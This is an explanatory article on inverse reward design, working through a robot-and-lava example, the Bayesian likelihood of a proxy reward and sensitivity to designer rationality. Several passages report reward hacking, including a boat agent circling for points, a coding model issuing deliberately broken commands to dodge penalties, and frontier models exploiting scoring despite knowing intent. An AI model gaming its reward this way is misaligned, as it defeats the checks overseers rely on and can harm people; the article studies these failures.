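# Inverse Reward Design: Inferring the True Objective from the Reward a Designer Wrote

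## Why a written reward can differ from what its designer wants

In inverse reward design, an artificial agent uses the reward function its designer wrote to estimate what the designer wants. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, and the agent chooses actions to get the highest total. An agent ordinarily treats this function as the full definition of its task. Under inverse reward design, it treats the function as evidence about the task, because designers forget things and measure the wrong things. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan proposed the method in *Inverse Reward Design*, presented at the NIPS machine learning conference in December 2017 and revised in 2020.

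### Agents that maximise reward

The usual mathematical setting for such an agent is the Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions. For example, a wheeled robot might have to cross ground that a map divides into squares. The *states* are the situations the robot can be in, here the squares it can occupy. The *actions* are its options in each state, here moving north, south, east or west. The *transitions* give the probability of each next state after an action, so a robot that steers north on loose gravel might go north nine times in ten and slide east otherwise. The *reward* assigns a number to each state, and the *horizon* is the number of steps before the run ends. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the robot's earlier path.

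An agent that has all of this can plan by working out how much reward each course of action would bring on average and choosing the one that would bring the most. A *trajectory*, usually written ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the sequence of states the agent passes through from start to finish. For the robot, a trajectory is a route.

Nobody writes a separate number for every square of every map. Designers choose a few measurable properties, the *features*, and give each one a *weight* that fixes how much it is worth. If φ(ξ) stands for the list of feature measurements along a trajectory and w for the list of weights, the reward of the trajectory is the weighted sum

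w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ).

A positive weight draws the agent towards a feature and a negative weight keeps it away. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng used rewards of this form and gave driving as a task where a designer may struggle to write one. The designer has to put a number on each trade-off, but even a good driver, who knows that speed and distance from the car ahead both matter, could probably not say how many seconds of delay one extra metre of distance is worth.

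### Alice's robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the problem using the example of a designer, Alice, who wants her robot to reach a target, preferably quickly and on dirt paths rather than grass. She writes a reward with three terms. For example, these might be +20 for reaching the target, −1 for each square of dirt on the way, which penalizes longer routes, and −3 for each square of grass.

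Alice tries her reward on a map with two routes, a shortcut across grass and a longer path on dirt. The robot takes the dirt path, as she hoped. Later it has to work on another map, which still has the dirt path but also has a shorter route across lava, a type of terrain Alice has never thought about.

| Route | Dirt squares | Grass squares | Lava squares | Total under Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
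| Across the grass (first map) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 20 − 2 − 12 = 6 |
| Round on dirt (both maps) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Across the lava (second map) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 20 − 3 − 0 = 17 |

The robot drives into the lava. Its planning is correct, since the lava route scores 17 and the path scores 12. Leaving lava out of the reward gave it a weight of zero, and because every square of dirt subtracts a point, lava became the ground with the smallest penalty on the map. Alice has in effect told the robot to prefer lava to dirt. Any lava weight below −2.5 would have kept it on the path, and the weight that reflects what Alice actually wants is surely far below that, but the robot has only the three terms she wrote.

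The reward that Alice wrote is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the one that would express what she wants, including her preferences about lava, and the agent never sees it. The first map is the *training environment*, a term that also covers an environment the designer only imagined while writing the reward. The second map is the *deployment environment*. An agent that maximises the proxy reward exactly as written, as this robot does, is a *literal agent*.

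If Alice had tested the robot on a map with lava, she would have seen the problem and added a term for lava to the reward. But she could only run that test if she thought of lava, and the same is true of anything else the robot might encounter.

### Side effects and reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two of the ways a designer can write the wrong reward, and the inverse reward design paper uses the same terms for them.

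Alice's mistake produces a *negative side effect*, which can happen when a designer writes an objective for one task and leaves out something else that matters. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. Because the reward depends only on the box, the robot does better by breaking the vase if that saves even a little time. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, just as Alice can add one for lava, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets or walls, and it may not be feasible to find and penalise every possible kind of damage. The designer also can't assume that these unplanned effects will be harmless on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disruption is more likely to make things worse than better.

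*Reward hacking* is a different failure. The designer includes what matters in the reward, but only through a measurement, and the agent finds a way to raise the measurement without achieving what the designer wants. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose reward depends on seeing no mess. It could earn that reward by cleaning, but also by switching off its own vision or covering the mess with something it cannot see through. In Alice's case, suppose the robot recognises the target by its yellow glow. On the first map only the target glows, so the robot identifies it correctly. On the second map lava glows too, so the robot heads for the lava because its sensor registers it as the target.

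The best-known real case is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game instead awards points for hitting targets along the route, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim well enough. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing each turn to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

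The boat example doesn't quite fit inverse reward design, because the boat went wrong in the very game it trained on, while Alice's reward worked where she tested it and failed somewhere else. The example fits only if we treat the training environment as the race the researchers imagined when they accepted the score as a reward. In that race, boats travel along the course, so a boat that hits more targets has also gone further. The researchers left the lagoon out of the race they imagined, just as Alice left lava out of her map.

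Reward hacking has since appeared in commercial products as well as games. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of reward hacking in AI models that write software, explains that training reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward, whether or not it is a real solution. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer, Cursor's coding model, had learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because their training process discarded such examples and so never penalised them. They corrected this by counting the broken commands as negative examples.

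The boat agent had no general knowledge of races, so it could not tell that circling in a lagoon was not the point. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that newer systems can often describe what their users intend and exploit the scoring anyway. Inverse reward design helps agents like the boat and the lava robot, which lack an estimate of the designer's intent, by giving them one to plan with. A better estimate would not be enough by itself for a model that can already state the intent but has learned in training to chase the score regardless.

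The training environment can hide both side effects and reward hacking, even though fixing them by hand would take different changes, such as adding a missing term or replacing a bad sensor. On a map without lava, a reward with no lava term produces the same route as one with a huge lava penalty. Similarly, if only the target glows, rewarding the robot for reaching glowing things produces the same route as rewarding it for reaching the target. In both cases, the designer sees the robot behave perfectly and has no reason to change anything. Because the two failures share this structure, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out to address both with one inference procedure.

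### The written reward as evidence

Researchers had already proposed other remedies by 2016. One was to penalise the agent for any change to its environment. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a naive version would give the agent a reason to resist every change, including natural ones and those made by other people. OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, letting people grade its behaviour, or training it on many similar games so that it learns a common-sense idea of what a race is for. Training on many games can fail much as Alice's reward does, because an agent that has learned from games where leaving the road matters little may conclude that it never matters much.

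The closest proposal to inverse reward design was one that Amodei and colleagues called reward uncertainty. Instead of having a single reward function, the agent would assign probabilities to a range of possible ones, and these probabilities would reflect that random changes tend to be bad. This gives the agent a reason to avoid large effects on the world. But a general aversion to change is imprecise, and it doesn't use the reward function in which the designer tried to specify what this particular agent should do.

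Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the proxy reward as an *observation* about the true reward, which the agent should interpret in the context in which the designer wrote it. Alice chose her three terms because they produced good behaviour on the map she had. They are therefore good evidence about dirt and grass, which were on the map, and hardly any evidence about lava, which was not. The abstract for the conference talk gives an example with cars. A designer who is thinking of clean roads writes a reward that leads to sensible driving on clean roads. When the car meets snow, it maximises the same reward and drives too fast. The designer never decided that this was a good speed for snow, because they had not considered snow when they wrote the reward.

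To turn an observation into a conclusion the method uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E it is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis were true. P(H | E) is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. Dividing by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the posteriors of all the competing hypotheses add up to one. In inverse reward design, each hypothesis is a candidate for the true reward, and the evidence is that the designer wrote this proxy with this training environment in mind.

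Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that Alice wants it off the grass and that she wants it on the grass. If she wants it off, there might be a 90 percent chance that she writes a reward that sends it around by the dirt path. If she wants it on, the chance that she settles for that reward might be 10 percent, because she would see it fail on her own map. When the robot sees that she wrote this reward, its probability that she wants it off the grass rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 0.9.

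Suppose the robot considers three hypotheses about lava: Alice wants the robot to avoid it, does not care about it, or wants the robot to drive through it. Her map had no lava, so her reward performs equally well there under all three, and she is equally likely to have written it. The likelihoods therefore cancel, and every posterior equals its prior. *Deep Safety* (Krakovna, 2018), a report on the 2017 NIPS conference, explains the method the same way, with lava-avoiding, lava-indifferent and lava-seeking rewards all equally likely. The robot still does not know what lava is worth, so it can be cautious and take the dirt path, whose value it does know.

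This reasoning depends on what was in Alice's first map. If that map had also contained the lava shortcut, and she had watched the robot drive across it and left her reward unchanged, the three terms would be the same. But she would have been very unlikely to keep them if she dreaded lava, so the robot would have good grounds to think that she does not mind it.

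## The inference problem and what it takes as known

The robot can learn something from Alice's reward only if it also knows what was on her first map, which other rewards she could have written, and how she expected it to respond to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make these requirements explicit. They first define the problem a designer like Alice faces, then define the inverse problem, in which the reward she wrote is evidence about her true objective.

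### The designer's problem

The definition comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), who asked in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* which reward function would serve a learning agent best. Their formulation includes an agent, a set of reward functions it could use, a range of environments it might face, and a *fitness function* that scores the agent's behavior over its whole lifetime. The best reward function is the one that gives the agent the highest average fitness across those environments. Singh and colleagues were thinking of evolution, which gave animals rewards such as hunger and curiosity, but the definition applies equally well to an engineer designing a reward function.

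Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adapt it into a *reward design problem* with four elements:

P = ⟨r*, M̃, R̃, π(· | r̃, M̃)⟩

- r* is the true reward, which takes the place of the fitness function. (Singh and colleagues use almost the same symbol for the best reward to give the agent, which is easy to trip over when reading the two papers together.)
- M̃ is a *world model*, meaning a Markov decision process without its reward. For Alice this is the first map and the ways the robot can move on it. A single world model replaces the range of environments.
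- R̃ is the set of proxy rewards that the designer could write. Alice has terms for the target, dirt and grass, so her set contains every choice of three weights.
- π(· | r̃, M̃) is the agent model. For any proxy r̃ it gives the probability of each trajectory the agent might follow in M̃. It describes what the designer believes about the agent, and she may be wrong.

The designer must pick a proxy from R̃ so that the behaviour she expects from the agent scores well under r*. Suppose Alice first tries a weight of −1 for grass. The grass route on her map then scores 20 − 2 − 4 = 14 and the dirt path scores 12, so the robot cuts across the lawn and she has to try again. Any grass weight below −1.5 makes the robot take the path, so her −3 is one of many solutions.

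Software can now do much of this work. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same definition, but replaces the fitness function with an instruction in ordinary language and a score for how well the agent's behaviour follows it. Over five rounds, the paper's system has an AI model write several candidate rewards as code, trains an agent on each, examines recordings of the results and revises the best candidate. When the instruction was to push a package gently to a target, a simulated humanoid trained on rewards from an earlier system, Eureka, threw or kicked the package, while one trained on the new system's rewards pushed it.

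### A limited agent or a limited designer

Alice's reward differs from what she wants because she forgot something. Singh and colleagues considered a different case, in which even a designer who makes no mistakes should write a reward that differs from the goal.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 time steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions and found that the best one penalised thirst, giving −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward included some penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because rewards that made quenching thirst too attractive left the agent too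 little time to eat.

The extra term compensates for the agent's limitations. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird that hunts for worms along three corridors and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, a reward for worms alone gives the bird no reason to prefer any direction. It does better with an additional reward for actions it has not taken recently, which makes it search systematically. The advantage disappears once the bird can plan eight steps ahead, because it can then plan a route to the worm from anywhere on the grid.

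Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the designer is the limited one. Their agent may plan very well, and the proxy differs from the true reward because people make mistakes. The formal definition covers both a limited agent and a mistaken designer, but the agent has to know which case it is in. Suppose a designer who cares only about eating adds a thirst penalty to help a weak learner. An agent can work out why the penalty is there if its agent model describes that weak learner. If it assumes, as the 2017 paper does, that the designer expected a near-perfect planner, it may conclude that she cares about thirst for its own sake.

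### Turning the problem around

In the *inverse* reward design problem the proxy is the thing observed and the true reward is missing:

⟨R, M̃, R̃, π(· | r̃, M̃), r̃⟩

The world model, the available proxies and the agent model are the same as before. The last element, r̃, is the proxy that the designer wrote, and R is a set of candidates for the true reward. R can differ from R̃. For example, Alice was able to write only three terms, but her robot can consider candidates with a fourth term for lava. The aim is to recover r*, or in practice to start from a prior and assign a probability to each candidate in R.

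To infer the true reward from the proxy, the agent needs to know how designers choose proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that earns more true reward in the training environment. So if Alice wants the robot to stay off the grass, she probably didn't give grass a weight of −1, though she might have done so by mistake. Weights of −2, −3 and −30 all make the robot take the dirt path, so she is equally likely to have written any of them.

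"Inverse Reward Design" compares this with how people interpret speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said "all". The listener considers what else the speaker could have said, and the agent likewise considers what else its designer could have written, which is why the problem includes R̃. If Alice's robot had no sensor for grass, she could not have written a penalty for it, so the robot could infer nothing from the missing penalty about how she feels about grass.

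The assumption requires designers to judge behaviour at least approximately by its true value, and sometimes they don't. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares automated systems of the kind that Lee and colleagues built. (It abbreviates iterative reward design as IRD, which other papers use for inverse reward design.) Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether the agents had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark scores for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but only weakly for tasks assisting a patient (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26). One robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. If a system selects rewards by such a score, the winning reward is evidence about the score. An agent that took it as evidence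 about the person's wishes would conclude that the force was acceptable.

Human designers can make a similar mistake. If Alice checks only that the robot arrives, and not which flower beds it crosses, every reward she accepts may penalize crossing them too little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple error model, which treats mistakes as independent, does not cover a designer with a consistent bias like this.

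### Which environment did the designer have in mind?

The 2017 paper assumes that the agent has the training environment. In an interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, a podcast on research into existential risk from AI, Hadfield-Menell described two ways to understand that environment.

One reading of the training environment is that it is the place where the developers tested the system. For example, a company that makes robots for tidying living rooms might fill a warehouse with mock homes, and its engineers might adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in all of them. The agent would then know the training environment because the company can give it a description of the warehouse.

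Alternatively, the training environment can be the situations the designer imagines the agent will meet, along with how the designer imagines it will act in them. Hadfield-Menell compared the agent to an employee who doesn't know what circumstances the boss was imagining, and so will have trouble interpreting the boss's stated goals and will miss things. This version covers more cases, including designers who never run a test, but it requires the agent to estimate what the designer was thinking.

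The choice of training environment can reverse the conclusion. If the training environment for the CoastRunners boat is the real game rather than the race the researchers imagined, their reward looks like evidence that they approved of circling in the lagoon. Hadfield-Menell's first reading avoids this conclusion only because he adds the condition that the designers kept revising the reward until the behaviour suited the environment. The boat's reward was a first attempt, so it does not meet that condition.

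An agent that is unsure what its designer considered can still compare how bad each mistake would be. If Alice's robot wrongly believes that she tested it on a map with a lava shortcut, it will take her unchanged reward as permission to drive into the lava. If it wrongly believes that she never considered lava, it will take the dirt path and score 12 instead of 17, which is a small loss. This difference is a reason to assume that the designer considered few possibilities, but a robot that assumed she had considered almost none would distrust the dirt as well.

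### A game with two turns

Hadfield-Menell also described inverse reward design to Filan as a cooperative game between a person and a robot. It belongs to a family called *assistance games*, in which both players want the person's goal achieved but only the person knows what it is. The person moves first, looking at the training environment and choosing a proxy reward. The robot then takes as many actions as it needs in a new environment that the person did not know about in advance. The true reward determines how well both have done.

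In this view, the reward Alice writes is a message to the robot, and so is the map she chooses. If she put a grass shortcut on the map to check that the robot would stay on the path, the shortcut is a sign that she cares about grass. The inference takes the map as given and doesn't account for what Alice meant by choosing it. Hadfield-Menell conceded this omission, saying that developers do not pick their test environments at random and often pick them to convey what they think is important.

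The robot's strategy is a good response to a designer who just writes a reward that works in the training environment. Filan also raised the problem that a designer who knew the robot reasoned this way might do something else, and the robot should then respond to that, and so on. Suppose Alice wants her robot to use gravel paths freely, and knows that it distrusts any terrain missing from her map. Giving gravel a positive weight would not help, because the map has no gravel and the weight would not change the robot's behaviour there. She would do better to add some gravel to the map and test the robot on it.

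Hadfield-Menell similarly replied that a designer who realises the test environment lacks something should add it, and the reward will then reflect it. He agreed that there is room for more coordination between the two players, but he built the model for designers who have not thought much about deployment. If Alice could foresee everything, she could write the true reward and the robot would have nothing to infer.

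A formal argument also supports assuming the less strategic designer. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish people who act *pedagogically*, choosing actions that will inform the robot, from people who act *literally*, without that aim. A robot can learn more from a pedagogic person if it correctly recognises them as one, but it may not know which kind of person it faces. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where both players share a payoff, the literal assumption is more robust to being wrong, and their experiments with human data supported this. The two-turn game has a shared payoff, and its designer is close to their literal person because she chooses a reward for how it works on her own map. A robot that assumes a literal designer may miss some of what a more strategic Alice meant to convey, but it is less likely to infer a message she did not intend.

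### Is an agent that interprets its orders less predictable?

Filan also compared the text editor Emacs, which puts on the screen exactly what the user types, with Google's search engine, which tries to work out what the user meant. Filan found Emacs much easier to predict, and suggested that predictability is very desirable in AI systems whose actions have large consequences. An agent that second-guesses its reward function seems to lose that predictability.

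Hadfield-Menell answered that predictability requires more work from the person. If a system can behave in many different ways, somebody has to supply enough information to pick out the right behaviour, and in complex settings a predictable AI system is often predictably bad. Taking commands literally works for Emacs partly because Emacs can do so much less.

Alice's literal robot is also less predictable than it looks. Anyone who knows both her reward and the second map can predict that it will drive into the lava, but Alice knows only the reward. If a robot keeps to familiar terrain whenever it can, she can rely on that without knowing what other terrain exists. When every route crosses unfamiliar terrain, the robot's choice depends on its prior and on how it handles uncertainty, and Alice may find both harder to reason about than three weights.

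Hadfield-Menell's first attempt to make an agent plan cautiously with its inferred rewards failed completely because the inference left an arbitrary constant in each reward function. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change the behaviour it explains, so the behaviour can't determine the constant. He found that the designer has to choose in advance a reference point on which all the candidate rewards agree. This choice determines what the agent falls back on when it is very uncertain. He told Filan that this is where "you put in the predictable part" of what the system will do.

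*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. It also analyses how performance suffers if the robot is wrong about which features people care about or how rational they are, and suggests that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but lean towards obedience. Inverse reward design is vulnerable to the same errors. For example, if R contains no reward that penalises lava, the robot cannot infer that Alice wants it to avoid lava.

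### A model without a training environment

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also study an agent whose proxy reward differs from its designer's true reward, but they set the problem up differently. They write r̂ for the proxy and ρ* for the environment in which the agent acts, and assume

r̂ ⊥ ρ* | r*.

In words, once we know the true reward, we learn nothing more about which proxy the designer wrote by learning about the environment. This condition alone does not contradict inverse reward design, since Alice also wrote her reward without knowing the second map. Their model differs mainly in having only one environment. Without a first map, the agent cannot take into account where the proxy was tried out, so it treats the weight Alice tested for grass the same way as her implicit zero for lava, which she never considered.

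The agent in this model learns its environment thoroughly and then maximises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it can stay above a safety threshold only if the proxy carries a huge amount of information about the true reward, at least the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome. The second is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer would have to specify as alternatives, because any one of them will probably turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

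Giving the agent Alice's first map would not by itself avoid this result. The bound applies to a proxy built from any message the designer sends in advance, including a map that carries no information about where the agent will end up. A more important disagreement is about what an agent can learn from one outcome about another. Marklund and colleagues assume that the true values of different outcomes are independent, or at best that outcomes fall into known groups with one value per group. Alice's robot assumes that value is a weighted sum of features, so whatever it learns about dirt on the first map applies to every route that crosses dirt.

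Marklund and colleagues propose, as one remedy, that the agent keep learning after the designer has written the reward, including by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. To ask, the agent has to know what to ask about. Alice's robot can tell that her map included dirt but not lava, so it has a reason to ask about the lava.

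## The probability of a proxy given a true reward

Before an agent can reason about lava, it has to work out what its designer's proxy reward implies about the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use their assumption about how designers choose proxies to define the probability of a proxy given a true reward. The agent predicts how it would behave under the proxy, scores that behaviour with a candidate true reward, and compares the score with those it would have earned under the other proxies the designer could have chosen.

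We can do the whole calculation by hand on a smaller version of Alice's map. Her robot can reach the target by two routes. Route A crosses 1 square of dirt and 2 of grass, and route B crosses 5 squares of dirt. Dirt is worth −1 per square, grass is worth −1 or −4, and lava is worth +8, −1 or −10. The map has no lava, but the robot has a lava sensor, so every reward must include a weight for lava. These weights make six possible reward functions. Alice can write any of the six, and the robot considers the same six as candidates for what she really wants. She writes the one with −4 for grass and −1 for lava.

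### From a proxy to the behaviour it produces

The calculation starts with the agent model, for which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use

π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(w̃·φ(ξ)).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probability of a trajectory is the exponential of its proxy reward, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all trajectories. (The paper prints w in this formula where it means the proxy weights w̃.) Each extra point of proxy reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Under Alice's proxy, route A scores −1 − 8 = −9 and route B scores −5. Route B is four points better and therefore about 55 times as likely, so Alice expects the robot to take it 98 percent of the time.

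The *feature expectations* φ̃ are the average features of this behaviour:

φ̃ = E[φ(ξ)], with ξ drawn from π(ξ | w̃, M̃).

For Alice's proxy, they are about 4.93 squares of dirt, 0.04 of grass and none of lava. An agent that always took the best route would cross exactly 5 squares of dirt and no grass. The rest of the example uses this simpler agent, as does *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018).

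Once the agent has φ̃, it no longer needs the proxy's weights, because proxies that produce the same behaviour in training have the same φ̃.

If the agent learns by trial and error, φ̃ also depends on how it learns. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), tested this in a version of the grid that Singh and colleagues used, where an agent has to drink before it can eat. They gave the same reward function to two standard learning algorithms. Over 5,000 training episodes, the agent's hunger was satisfied for an average of 232,055 time steps with one algorithm and 107 with the other. A designer who tried the reward with the first algorithm would have kept it, while one who used the second would have rejected it. An agent model that assumes a near-perfect planner gives the same φ̃ in both cases, so it can't account for this difference.

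### Scoring the behaviour by the true reward

The designer cares about how much *true* reward the behaviour earns. Rewards are weighted sums of features, so the average true reward is the dot product of the true weights and the average features, w*·φ̃. If Alice's true grass weight is −4, a proxy that sends the robot along route B earns −5 and one that sends it along route A earns −9. If the weight is −1, route B still earns −5 but route A earns −3.

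Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then assume that the designer chooses among proxies in the same noisy way that the agent chooses among trajectories:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

This is the likelihood. Its exponential describes how the designer picks proxies by the true reward they lead to, while the exponential in the agent model describes how the agent picks trajectories by their proxy reward.

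The exponential form is older than inverse reward design. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace it to Luce's choice axiom, a rule from mathematical psychology under which the probability of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. Making desirability an exponential function of reward gives the formula above, usually called *Boltzmann rationality*. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer another justification. If all we know about a person is that their choices are, on average, within some margin of the best available, then the Boltzmann distribution is the one with maximum entropy, meaning it assumes as little as possible beyond that fact. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller β.

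The number β is the *designer rationality*. At β = 0 every score is exp(0) = 1, so the designer is equally likely to write any proxy and the agent learns nothing from her choice. At β = 1 each extra point of true reward makes a proxy about 2.7 times as likely. When β is very large, the designer almost never writes a proxy that falls short of the best available. Jeon and colleagues point out that her proxy then works as a constraint. The behaviour it produces must earn at least as much true reward as the behaviour from any alternative proxy. For Alice's map, this means −5 ≥ −1 + 2g, where g is the true grass weight, so g can be at most −2.

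The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every true weight is equivalent to doubling β. So β = 1 is not a neutral setting, although many researchers use it, either explicitly or by leaving β out.

### The posterior and its normalising constant

The likelihood so far is only a proportionality. To get a probability, the agent has to divide the score of Alice's proxy by the total score of all the proxies she could have written. For a candidate true reward w,

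P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w·φ̃(w̃)) / Z̃(w),

Z̃(w) = Σ exp(β w·φ̃(w̃′)), summed over every proxy w̃′ in R̃.

Writing φ̃(w̃′) is a reminder that each proxy in the sum has its own feature expectations. Z̃(w) is the *normalising constant*, and if there are infinitely many proxies the sum becomes an integral. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃(w̃)) / Z̃(w)] × P(w),

where P(w) is the prior probability of the candidate.

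One conference reviewer of Inverse Reward Design found it "a very strange statement" that this normalising constant should sum over *proxy* rewards, since the denominator in Bayes' rule sums over possible *true* rewards. The reviewer worried that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were confused about their central idea, but revised the score after a clarification.

The calculation contains both sums. The denominator of Bayes' rule is the overall probability that Alice would write this proxy, averaged over everything she might want. It is the same for every candidate, so the agent can ignore it and rescale the results at the end to add up to one. Z̃(w) is part of the likelihood. It takes one thing Alice might want and adds up the scores of all the ways she could have tried to express it. If she wanted something else, the same proxies would have different scores and the total would change. It is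 constant only across proxies for a given candidate.

In Alice's case, the inference would fail without Z̃(w). Her proxy sends the robot along route B, which has no grass and earns −5 under all six candidates, so the top half of the fraction is always exp(−5), or 0.0067. An agent that started with equal probabilities would then end with them, and it would learn nothing about grass from Alice's decision to send it the long way round. The agent can tell the candidates apart only by the reward each gives the route she avoided, which enters the calculation through Z̃(w).

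Of the six proxies, the three with a grass weight of −4 lead to route B and the three with −1 lead to route A. With β = 1, the normalizing constant is therefore 3 × exp(−5) plus 3 times the exponential of route A's return under the true reward.

| True grass weight | Route A earns | Route B earns | Z̃(w) | Likelihood of Alice's proxy | Posterior of each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −9 | −5 | 0.0206 | 0.327 | 29.7% |
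| −1 | −3 | −5 | 0.1696 | 0.040 | 3.6% |

Each row stands for three candidates, one for each lava weight. The posterior probability that the true grass weight is −4 is 89 percent, while the three lava weights remain equally likely because no training route crosses lava. If Alice hardly minded grass, three of her six options would have given her a route worth two points more, and she would probably have written one of those, whereas if she minded it a lot, none of the options would have been better than the one she wrote. With the 2017 paper's noisier agent model, in which the agent occasionally takes the worse route, the figure is 87 percent.

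The constant also prevents the agent from favouring candidates just because they give high rewards to everything. The example leaves out the 20 points for reaching the target. Including them would multiply the score of Alice's proxy by exp(20), but both routes reach the target, so every term in Z̃(w) would be multiplied by the same factor, which would cancel. An agent that used the scores alone would favour whichever candidate gave the largest bonus for reaching the target, although such a bonus does not help explain Alice's choice.

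This sum is easy to compute with six proxies and two routes. With many proxies, the agent would have to plan a route for each one, so in practice it has to estimate the constant.

### Getting β wrong

The agent has to be told β or estimate it, and the posterior depends heavily on it:

| β | Likelihood if grass is −4 | Likelihood if grass is −1 | Posterior on −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 50% |
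| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 57% |
| 1 | 0.327 | 0.040 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.006 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.00002 | 99.995% |

Suppose Alice made a mistake and her true grass weight is −1. At β = 1, the robot still gives that weight an 11 percent chance, which a cautious planner can take into account. At β = 5, it gives that weight about a 1 in 22,000 chance and would need much more evidence to correct its belief. If instead Alice wrote what she meant and the robot assumes β = 0.1, it is less sure than it should be but still favors the right answer.

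Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulations. Their simulated people demonstrated routes across coloured grids, compared pairs of routes, or stopped a robot partway. Overestimating β harmed the inference much more than underestimating it, so they recommend guessing low when no good estimate exists. They also prove that if a person's choice was a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

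Their argument for the other half of the asymmetry is weaker. They claim that when the person never makes mistakes, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the agent assumes. But the printed proof leaves out the normalising constant, and the claim fails with it restored. If Alice's true grass weight were −3, route B would be the right choice, but at β = 1 a candidate weight of −4 would have a higher likelihood (0.327 against 0.294), because the wrong route would have lost her more reward. The likelihood therefore slightly favours stronger preferences. This doesn't undermine the simulations, where low guesses of β did little harm.

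Ghosal and colleagues suggest estimating β by asking people to pursue a reward that the agent already knows, then measuring how close they come. For a reward designer, this could mean showing her the route she is supposed to produce and seeing which proxies she writes. But the result would depend on her tools as well as her skill. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between reward functions for the hunger-and-thirst grid. In one condition they saw only the reward functions, and in the other they also saw a score for how closely each function's ranking of behaviours matched a domain expert's. The score raised their success rate at picking rewards that trained capable agents by 41 percent, and 82 percent preferred having it. So the same designer can have a higher β when she sees how a reward ranks behaviour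 than when she sees only the reward function.

### Which alternatives go into the sum

Z̃(w) sums over proxies, so the robot's posterior depends on how many proxies Alice could have written. Suppose she could also have written a grass weight of −5 or −6. Both send the robot along route B, as −4 does, so they add no new behaviour. But nine of her twelve proxies now lead to route B, so a designer who chose carelessly would be more likely to pick one that does. If the robot still considers the original six candidates, its posterior on a true weight of −4 drops from 89 percent to 77 percent.

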